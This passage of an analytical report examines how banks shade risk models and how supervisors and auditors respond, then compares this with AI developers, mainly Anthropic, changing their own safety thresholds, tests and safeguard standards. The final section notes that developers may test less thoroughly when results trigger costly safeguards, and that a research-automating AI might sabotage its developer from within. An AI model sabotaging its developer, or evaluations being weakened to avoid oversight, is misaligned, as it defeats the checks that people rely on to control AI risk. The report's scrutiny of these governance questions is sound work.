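The firm effect accounts for anything that makes a borrower risky in a given year, and the bank effect for anything that makes a bank generally cautious or careless in that year. The coefficient δ measures the remaining difference between loans under the two rules. Behn and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that reduces the bank's capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

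### What the German comparison leaves open

The bank effect does not control for differences between models within a bank. If banks moved the portfolios with the most optimistic models first, the regression would wrongly attribute that optimism to the rules. But supervisors generally approved the better-tested models first, and the approved models were better at distinguishing defaulting borrowers from sound ones.

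Among loans that had already moved, the researchers also found that banks with less capital gave lower default estimates for the same firm in the same year. The underestimation was worst for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Part of that gap would appear even if all errors were accidental, because sorting loans by their estimates puts accidental underestimates in the bottom group. But accidental overestimates should then collect in the top group and make defaults there less frequent than estimated, whereas they were 1.2 times as frequent.

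If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

The best innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's chance of default at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, and the true figure is 1.0%. Under the model-based approach, the first bank needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and wins the business. The register then records 0.8%. Each bank is right on average about all the firms it assesses but too optimistic about those it lends to. Under the standardized approach, a low estimate doesn't reduce the capital a loan needs, so the problem should be smaller.

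The timing of the loans fits this explanation. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved. But in 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues point out, however, that the same pattern would appear if banks ignored unfavourable information about new borrowers, for whom a supervisor had no earlier estimate to compare.

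Banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, even to the same firm in the same period, which suggests that they did not really think those borrowers were safer. However, the researchers had to work out the interest rates from companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, fewer than 12,000 yearly loan observations.

Whichever explanation is right, requiring approval for model changes would have missed much of this problem, because the model's inputs or the set of borrowers could change while the approved model stayed the same.

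### Several banks' estimates for the same loan

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared banks with more and less capital, using US supervisory data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Fifteen banks reported default estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, and the researchers measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

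Some banks consistently gave low estimates and others high ones, with average differences from the median ranging from 25% below to 69% above. Banks with a lower ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets gave lower estimates. For each percentage point decrease in this ratio, the estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical 0.7%. Reverse causation can't easily explain this, because a low estimate reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the capital ratio.

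A bank with little capital may be run by people who worry less about risk and would make optimistic estimates under any rules. Plosser and Santos therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained. The link was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. They also tested whether the estimates explained the interest rates that lead banks charged. The estimates explained less at banks with little capital, so those banks seem to have set interest rates using information that they left out of their reported estimates.

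They also considered whether banks with little capital joined only the loans about which they were unusually optimistic. A lead bank has less freedom to choose, because it has usually arranged the loan and has a relationship with the borrower. Among lead banks reporting on new loans, the link with capital was stronger, rather than weaker as this explanation would predict.

One limitation is that the data show which banks' estimates were low compared with others', not which were wrong. The median is also a weak benchmark, because on average only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. Finally, some of the banks were still in a parallel run and could not yet use their estimates to reduce their capital, although they already had a reason to develop a model that would give low figures later.

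Banks' risk estimates also differ for reasons unrelated to capital. An earlier Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found large differences in their default estimates for shared loans, but only a few of the banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also uses confidential supervisory data, and traces the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. One bank's low estimate therefore shows little by itself, and the useful evidence that incentives matter is that low estimates come disproportionately from banks that need them.

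Pressure in one part of a bank can also affect risk figures in another. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when their trading risk was higher, especially if they had no capital to spare. Someone investigating a breach on a trading desk would probably not think to check the loan models.

### Stress-test models that changed between tests

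A study of the European Banking Authority's stress tests comes closest to the case of a bank changing its model in response to a result. The authority gives large EU banks a hypothetical recession, and each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years. Supervisors challenge the projections and then use the results in setting each bank's capital requirement. Each bank sees the scenario before it submits its figures, so it can run its old model first and change the model if it dislikes the result.

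Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the tests of 2014 and 2016. They could not see the banks' actual models, so they estimated them from how each bank's projected loan losses varied with economic growth, unemployment and inflation in different countries. They then split the change in losses between the two tests into three parts:

change in projected losses = effect of different loans + effect of the new scenario + effect of the new model

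Last, they ran the estimated 2014 model on the 2016 loans and scenario. The new models reduced losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most. With the old models, losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by 1.7% of the banks' core capital on average, and by 15% for the ten banks that gained most from the changes. In the 2014 test, the 2016 models gave higher losses than the 2014 models the banks had used.

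Some of the changes look like real improvements. Banks whose models had underpredicted losses most in 2014 tended to raise their projections, and models improved more at banks with thin capital buffers, possibly because supervisors examined those banks more closely. But the models' overall ability to predict loan losses stayed about the same or improved only slightly. If banks had changed their models mainly to correct errors, the improvement would probably have been clearer.

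Estimation error could also account for part of the correlation. If the researchers' version of a bank's 2014 model overstates what the bank would have lost in the 2016 scenario, it exaggerates both the damage from the new scenario and the benefit of the new model. The two would then appear linked even if the bank had changed nothing.

Investors' reaction is harder to explain away. When the 2016 results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring banks' debts against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more. If investors had thought the banks' loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would let the banks pay out more in dividends and leave less to protect their creditors.

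### Banks that reported too much risk

Earlier research on VaR had found the opposite problem. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) found that VaR at large US banks in the late 1990s tended to be too high. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions where 74 were expected.

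Assuming a normal distribution, the frequency of exceptions gives a rough estimate of how wrong VaR was. The table shows this estimate for the Canadian banks and for the three periods in the data of Begley and colleagues.

| Banks and period | Exceptions | Expected | Implied error in VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Canadian banks | 2 in total | 74 | 49% too high |
| 16 large banks, 2002–2006 | 0.09 a quarter | 0.63 | 28% too high |
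| 16 large banks, 2007–2009 | 1.52 a quarter | 0.63 | 15% too low |
| 16 large banks, 2010–2013 | 0.15 a quarter | 0.63 | 21% too high |

Pérignon and colleagues estimate that individual banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%. They attribute this to extreme caution and to the way banks combined the VaR of different businesses, which made too little allowance for how rarely all the businesses have large losses on the same day.

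Part of the apparent caution may come from a flawed test. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks compared VaR with profits that included fees, commissions and intraday trading results, none of which VaR is meant to cover. Suppose the daily gains and losses on a desk's positions have a standard deviation of $10 million, so that its true 99% VaR is $23.3 million, and the desk also earns a steady $5 million a day in fees. Its positions have to lose more than $28.3 million before the test records an exception, which happens about 0.6 times a year instead of 2.5, so an accurate model looks too cautious. The desk could report a VaR of only $18.3 million, more than a fifth too low, and still have the expected 2.5 exceptions a year.

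### Caution in calm markets, understatement under pressure

The two sets of findings mostly cover different conditions. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found both patterns at large banks. VaR was highly conservative before the financial crisis, but during the crisis, exceptions were far too frequent and came in clusters.

Incentives could produce this switch. In comments on the work of Berkowitz and O'Brien, Manganelli (2001) noted that supervisors penalize a VaR only when it is too low. A bank with plenty of capital gives up little by overstating its risk, and it avoids awkward questions. When capital runs short, overstating risk immediately becomes expensive, while any penalty for understating it comes later, when the bank may have recovered.

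Models that respond slowly to price movements could produce much the same switch without any strategy by the banks, as they did in March 2020. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaR with GARCH, which adjusts its volatility estimate quickly after large price movements. This was the most accurate method they tried for the crisis, so banks could evidently have measured their risk better with a faster model.

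Slow models probably explain much of the general rise in exceptions in 2007–2009. They don't explain why a German bank's estimate for a company depended on whether the estimate affected capital, or why US banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same loan. Both causes probably played a part in trading, but nobody has managed to measure how much each contributed.

A record of few exceptions, or days when losses exceeded VaR, is weak support for lowering VaR during a breach. JPMorgan used such a record to defend its 2012 model change, but exceptions were rare at large banks generally in those years. They had also been rare just before the financial crisis, which showed that VaR had been much too low.

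### Intent and timing

None of these studies can show what anyone at a bank intended. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about "explicit manipulation" or "outright fraud". The same low average could come from a manager's instruction, from loan officers who give new clients the benefit of the doubt, or from a committee that picks whichever of two respectable models requires less capital. Even the interest rates show only that somebody at the bank had priced in the risk, and the person who estimated the default probability may not have known about it.

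The studies also measure pressure from capital requirements, not from a bank's internal limits, and their data are infrequent. Begley and colleagues had quarterly data, the German researchers mostly used one observation a year, and the two stress tests were two years apart. JPMorgan's breach and its change of model were two weeks apart and would fall within a single quarterly observation. A direct test of whether banks change models to escape breaches would need the daily VaR, the limit and the date of every model change at many banks. EU supervisors receive notice of changes to capital models, which would supply some of the dates, but records of the limits and the models used to monitor them are in the banks' own files.

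## Theory and a field experiment on who picks and pays the measurer

A bank knows more about its own positions than its supervisor does, and it usually gains by reporting less risk than it believes it has. A supervisor who relies on the bank's model gets better information than one who ignores it, but also gives the bank room to slant that information. Economists have worked out when each choice is better, and how penalties and inspections change the answer. Someone else could do the measuring instead, but then the result may depend on who picks and pays that person. The best experiment on that question took place among factories in India.

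### A bank with two defensible models

Suppose a bank has two risk models and could defend either of them to its supervisor. It needs $300 million of capital under the cautious model and $200 million under the lenient one. Capital costs the bank 8% a year more than borrowed money, so showing only the lenient model saves it $8 million a year. If the bank privately believes the cautious model, it will still show the lenient one unless:

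chance of detection × penalty > $8 million

The penalty has to be more than $40 million if the chance of detection is 20%, and more than $160 million if it is 5%.

Detection is hard because an inspector who finds the cautious model in the bank's files hasn't proved that the bank believed it. The supervisor can instead fine the bank if its losses later turn out larger than the lenient model made likely. Suppose the chance of such losses in a given year is 20% if the cautious model is right and 5% if the lenient one is right. With a fine of $100 million, a bank that believes the cautious model would expect to pay an average of $20 million a year, while a bank that believes the lenient one would expect to pay $5 million.

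| What the bank believes | Saving from the lenient model | Expected fine | What the bank shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious model is right | $8 million | $20 million | The cautious model |
| The lenient model is right | $8 million | $5 million | The lenient model |

The supervisor doesn't need to find out what either bank believed. Any fine between $40 million and $160 million has this effect. A smaller fine would deter neither bank from using the lenient model, and a larger one would deter even the bank that honestly believes in it. The range shrinks as the two models become harder to tell apart. If the chances were 20% and 15%, only fines between $40 million and about $53 million would work.

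The backtesting multiplier for trading models adds at most a third to required capital. In this example, that would cost the bank $5.3 million a year, which is less than the $8 million it saves. Even certain detection therefore wouldn't deter the bank unless it also feared losing permission to use the model.

Sizova comes to a similar view in *Banks Next Top Model*. In that theory, a bank pays a penalty if its investment fails, and the penalty depends on how much risk it reported. A bank that cares only about its average result reports honestly if:

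capital saved by reporting slightly less risk = chance of failure × resulting increase in the penalty

So the banks that report the least risk must face the largest penalties. Banks that dislike uncertainty need less of a threat.

Sizova then collected the changes to risk models that 17 banks disclosed from 2002 to 2019. Banks that had often understated their risk were less likely to report a switch to a model that required more capital, although the penalties should have pushed them toward stricter models. Sizova concludes that regulators set the penalties as if banks were more risk-averse than they are. The data include only changes that banks reported, so some corrections may be missing. Sizova also warns that the newest international rules halve the penalty, but they halve the basic multiplier too, so the penalty is proportionally unchanged.

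### Fines that arrive too late

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, worked out a more general version of the problem. The players are a regulator and a bank that lends out insured deposits. The regulator knows which risk models are plausible and how likely each is to be right, but only the bank knows which one is right. They move in this order:

1. The regulator publishes a capital requirement for each model, and a penalty for each combination of model and later defaults.
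2. The bank learns which model is right and reports either that one or a more optimistic one. A false report has a cost, because the bank must persuade the supervisor and may make worse decisions itself, and the cost grows with the size of the lie.
3. The bank lends as much as its capital requirement allows.
4. Some borrowers default, and the bank pays any penalty.

If the models predict clearly different losses, the regulator can use fines like the one above to get both honest reports and accurate capital requirements. Fines work less well when the models differ only on rare, very large losses. Suppose the two models in the example differ only on losses above $200 million. A bank that showed the lenient model has $200 million of capital. By the time its losses prove the model wrong, the bank has failed and can't pay a fine.

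Colliard finds three ways around this, all of them expensive. The regulator can promise to rescue failing banks that reported cautiously and let the others fail. It can require enough capital that every bank survives long enough to pay a fine, though safe banks then hold more than they need. Or it can reward banks that report high risk by letting them keep more of their profits. The promise of selective rescue seems the least believable, because governments tend to rescue large banks in a crisis, whatever they reported.

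This is a serious limit on penalties, because supervisors most want a bank's expertise on rare losses, where public data are scarce. Penalties also work slowly for loans, because a credit-risk model typically forecasts defaults over a year, and a supervisor may wait many years for enough results to show that a bank was too optimistic.

Colliard's theory also predicts that banks will choose more optimistic models when demand for loans is booming. But a model fitted honestly to recent data also becomes more optimistic in a boom, so optimism then is weak evidence that a bank is shading its model. A change in the capital rules provides a cleaner test, because it changes how much a bank gains from a low risk estimate without changing the data behind the estimate.

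### What a fixed formula costs

A supervisor who can't impose useful fines can make shading less profitable by basing capital requirements less on the bank's model. In the example, the supervisor might require $225 million under the lenient model and $275 million under the cautious one. The saving from the lenient model then falls from $8 million a year to $4 million. If it costs the bank $5 million to get the supervisor to accept a model the bank doesn't believe, shading no longer saves the bank money. But a safe bank then holds $25 million more capital than it needs, and a risky one holds $25 million less than it needs.

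A fixed standard formula is the extreme case. If every bank must hold $250 million, none has a reason to understate risk in its model, but the errors double to $50 million in either direction. A flat charge also gives banks a reason to make riskier loans, because a risky loan earns more interest than a safe one and needs no more capital.

Tolerating some shading can therefore be better than banning internal models. Suppose half of all banks are safe and need $200 million, and half are risky and need $300 million. Under the formula, every risky bank is $50 million short. Under internal models, a risky bank that shows the lenient model is $100 million short, and the others hold the right amount. Internal models leave a smaller total shortfall than the formula if fewer than half of the risky banks shade, and a larger one if more than half do. They also spare safe banks from holding capital they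 don't need.

The bank data suggest that weaker banks understate their risk more, which a supervisor can't correct with a single multiplier. If every bank understated its risk by 20%, multiplying all the figures by 1.25 would fully correct them.

The final version of the paper, Colliard (2019), adds supervisors who can audit models at a cost. These supervisors make capital requirements less sensitive to risk, partly to save on audits. A national supervisor may also want capital requirements that differ from the international rules, and then its best policy is to tolerate biased models. When a supervisor approves an optimistic model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the bank fooled the supervisor or the supervisor was content with the result.

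Colliard is sceptical of adding a minimum capital requirement on top of internal models. A minimum reduces misreporting when there is only one bank, but when several banks compete for the same borrowers, it forces the safest ones to lend less, which raises interest rates. Higher rates make lending more profitable for riskier banks that are still above the minimum, so they have more reason to choose an optimistic model and lend more. This effect depends on banks being unable to raise new capital cheaply, and its size in practice is unclear. It is still a reason to watch the riskier banks when a minimum takes effect, as well as the banks it constrains.

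### Inspections that make a bank learn less

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) show in *Regulating a Model* that a supervisor's demand to see every model a bank has can backfire, even if inspection is free, because the bank decides how much to find out in the first place.

In the theory, neither the bank nor the regulator knows at the start how good an investment is. The regulator announces how likely it is to discover everything the bank learns. The bank then builds its models and chooses which ones to show the regulator. After seeing the results available to it, the regulator allows or forbids the investment. If it allows the investment, the bank decides whether to go ahead.

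In their numerical example, a bank owes $1 and holds $1 in cash plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that returns $2 or nothing. The bank faces four equally likely situations.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Total gain from investing | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $0.30 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| B | 40% | $0.30 | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
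| C | 40% | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| D | 80% | $1.00 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

Shareholders' payoff is higher than the total payoff because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss if the project fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation D, while shareholders want it to invest in both B and D. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a rough one that only separates A from the rest.

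If the regulator sees everything, it lets a bank with the detailed model invest only in D, which is worth $0.15 to shareholders on average. With only the rough model, nobody can tell B, C and D apart. Investing in all three is worthwhile on average, so the regulator allows it, and shareholders gain $0.185. The bank therefore builds only the rough model, and the total gain is $0.05.

If the regulator instead commits not to look, the bank builds both models, shows the rough one, and uses the detailed one to avoid C. Shareholders gain $0.205 and the total gain doubles to $0.10. The regulator does better by letting the bank keep a second, hidden model.

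If the bank owes only $0.80, however, the regulator should inspect everything, and the total gain rises to $0.15. The bank's shareholders then have more of their own money at stake, so even under full inspection the detailed model is worth more to them than the rough one ($0.15 against $0.125). More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that limiting inspection helps only when the bank's gain from detailed knowledge is moderate. Full inspection is best when the gain is large, because the bank will build the model anyway, and when the gain is so small that almost any inspection would deter the bank from building it.

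A bank with a large trading desk needs good models to make money, so it is probably one that a supervisor should inspect fully. The argument for limiting inspection also depends on the regulator keeping a promise not to look, which would be difficult after a scandal. By the time of a breach, the bank has already built its models, so inspecting them can't discourage it from building them, although it may affect what the bank builds next.

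A fine for knowingly taking a bad risk gives a bank a reason to avoid finding out whether a risk is bad. Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that their theory also fits a drug company studying side effects. An AI developer whose test results trigger costly safeguards has a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In these theories, the bank measures its own risk. Many industries use outside auditors instead, but the audited company usually picks and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state.

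Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

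The prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely used them.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the reform.

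| | Usual system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 84%. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

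The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, which rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. The result also counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier researchers, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial, because these auditors could report accurately when doing so no longer lost them business.

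Plants under the reform also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

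### Why the parts of the reform need each other

The researchers tested the reform as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. But that comparison wasn't randomized, and something else may have changed at the start of the second year.

There is a good theoretical case for keeping the parts together. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency, which works against the repeat checks. Random assignment stops plants from shopping around, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will still invent readings. Central payment at a fixed rate means the plant can no longer openly reward a favourable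 report.

Duflo and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from credit ratings, a comparison of one agency paid by the companies it rates with another paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Reputation can counteract this pressure. In a separate study of the Gujarat market, the team found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep audits accurate under the usual system.

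The trial's repeat measurements would be hard to reproduce for risk models. The colleges could return to the same chimney or drain within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant by the same method. But two competent reviewers of a VaR model can honestly disagree, so a supervisor who paid them for matching each other would reward conformity. Paying for accuracy works better where the supervisor can check estimates against later results, which is possible for daily trading losses but rarely for a once-in-a-generation loss.

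Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the trial, it had ordered utilities to cut off about one plant in ten. It reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, which probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Accurate reports might have had no effect on pollution if the regulator had not acted on them.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude. They also suggest adjusting the design where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. A financial auditor might stay with a randomly assigned company for several years, since changing auditors every year would waste much of what each had learned. The same would apply to reviewers of a bank's trading models and evaluators in proposals for pooled funding of AI testing.

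## Changes AI developers made to their own safety thresholds and tests

AI developers mostly work without auditors of the kind Gujarat tried. They write their own thresholds, design the tests and judge the results, and they can change any of these by publishing a new version of their safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, so its changes are the easiest to trace. Several of these changes came within days of a release or an assessment they affected.

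### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, required staff to run full tests on any system notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. They had to test it without its safety training, which can hide dangerous abilities, and try to draw out as much of its ability as a realistic attacker could. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the system was safely below each capability threshold.

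If the company could not show that a system was below the threshold, it had to act as though the system had crossed it. It then needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to protect against misuse by customers and theft of the system's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If these safeguards weren't ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the system or delete the weights, and it could not train anything as capable until its security met the standard.

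An AI developer's test results, and the judgement drawn from them, correspond to a bank's VaR. The capability threshold corresponds to the limit, and adding safeguards or pausing corresponds to selling positions. Anthropic's rule on uncertainty was stricter than JPMorgan's practice in 2012, because Anthropic had to treat doubt as a breach, while JPMorgan trusted a risk model that had barely been tested.

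Once a bank has sold $270 million of a position, everyone can see that the position is smaller, but somebody at an AI developer has to judge whether new safeguards are strong enough. At Anthropic, the same two officers also made that judgement. Having to make this judgement gives a developer an extra way to end a breach. The table separates four kinds of change.

| What changes | Effect | Example | Nearest bank case |
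|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | A more capable system stays below it | Anthropic's threshold for automated research, 2026 | Lehman raises its limit |
| The test | The same system gets a different result | Anthropic's autonomy tasks, 2024 | JPMorgan replaces its VaR model |
| The required response | Crossing the threshold demands less | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Credit Suisse leaves a breach open for months |
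| The reading of the text | The words stay the same but the duty shrinks | OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Lehman's "binding" limit becomes a guideline |

### The tests Anthropic replaced in 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a system's abilities, such as letting the system reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for.

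The new version relaxed several of the same rules. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and made the sixfold margin an informal estimate. It also stopped naming tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a system was far enough below each threshold.

None of the four lapses sounds serious, and outsiders wouldn't have known about most of them if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. Anthropic also had sensible reasons for changing its testing rules. Testing every three months had pushed staff to run tests often rather than well, and the best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. But when a policy names its tests, replacing one means changing the policy, and the change appears in the public changelog. Since October 2024, Anthropic has been able to replace a test without amending its policy, so the changelog is a good record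 of changes to thresholds and safeguards but can miss changes to tests.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote specifying whom its ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The standard had required protection against all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment also excluded any "sophisticated insider", which Anthropic defined as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. On May 22, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping amateurs make weapons.

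Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and argued in the changelog that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. It said that few employees would be able to steal the weights, and that a large number of amateurs would more likely get dangerous help by tricking the public version of the system than by obtaining stolen weights. It also said that the main danger from a system that could automate research was that it might sabotage the company from within.

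Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the change the day after the release. He doubted that it was minor, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get this access. The group might be a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who worked with weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also pointed out that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. In the standard, the company still promised strong protection against criminal groups, and it was hard to see how it could provide that without guarding against misuse of those accounts.

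Greenblatt also disagreed about research systems. He argued that theft would matter a great deal at that threshold, because a less careful developer that stole a system able to do a junior researcher's work could speed up its own progress considerably.

His more serious concern was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance just before the amendment. If its security already met the old standard, it is unclear why it needed a new one that week. He offered two possible innocent explanations. The company might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company covered until the policy changed. The policy allowed interim measures, so a gap would not have been a violation if the company had used them.

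The dates and the two wordings are public and undisputed. They show that Anthropic weakened a requirement about a week before it first applied to a released system, but not that the company would have failed the old requirement or that the release was the reason for the change. To settle those two questions, someone would need to know how good Anthropic's security was on May 13 and when work on the amendment began.

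One reply to Greenblatt defended late changes in general, arguing that when developers don't understand a risk well beforehand, they will learn more as the decision approaches, and an unbiased developer will sometimes learn that its standard was too strict. Greenblatt partly agreed, but said that outsiders need time to react to a change before it takes effect. The commenter then suggested a short period for public comment. EU banks have to give supervisors two weeks' or two months' notice of many changes that don't need approval, while Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

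Opus 4's test result was uncertain, and Anthropic took the more burdensome reading by treating the model as over the threshold. The problem was that Anthropic also changed what being over the threshold required.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release systems capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, removed that language. It separated the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and moved the most demanding safeguards to the second group.

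Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its systems passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful systems were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

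The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since an organization trying to hide a weaker commitment would probably have chosen this less noticeable option.

Anthropic's broader argument is that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Companies in other industries make a similar case. Lehman stopped enforcing its cap on deal sizes because it had lost profitable business under the cap. But Anthropic also claims that a pause could increase the total risk to society, whereas a bank that turns down a deal rarely makes the financial system more dangerous. That claim depends on whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic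 paused, and on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes them safer. Nobody can measure either with much confidence, and Anthropic benefits commercially if the answers favour continuing. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was dropping the commitment in anticipation.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had weakened its promises about future safeguards but had not lowered any already in place. For example, security strong enough to stop state-level thieves went from a company commitment to a recommendation for the industry.

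They also point out that the old commitment was always conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many readers evidently took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

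They disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more positively. They thought that if Anthropic wasn't going to pause in practice, it was better for the company to say so openly than to keep the promise and use the exception. A company also has a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold when the required response would hurt it. Economists found the same problem with banks, which have less reason to understate their risks when capital requirements depend less on the reported figures. Anthropic now has less to lose from measuring honestly, but the measurements also trigger less of a response.

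Their remaining objections are substantial. A company that admits to unacceptable risk in a report justifying a release will attract less attention than one that breaks a promise to pause, and other companies may weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic's example. Without giving up much, Anthropic could also have kept more firm commitments, such as requiring its board to approve the release of systems above some level of capability.

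In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. It also keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic counted the goal as completed in October 2026. Anyone can compare the original wording with the claimed result, but Anthropic itself set the goal, compared its method with the outsiders and graded the result.

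The company can still pause without a commitment to do so, as it did with general releases in November 2026.

### Four wordings of the research threshold

In 2026, Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more often than any other threshold. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table summarizes the successive wordings.

| Version | In force from | When a system or the company crosses the threshold |
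|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The system can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The system could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help |
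| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

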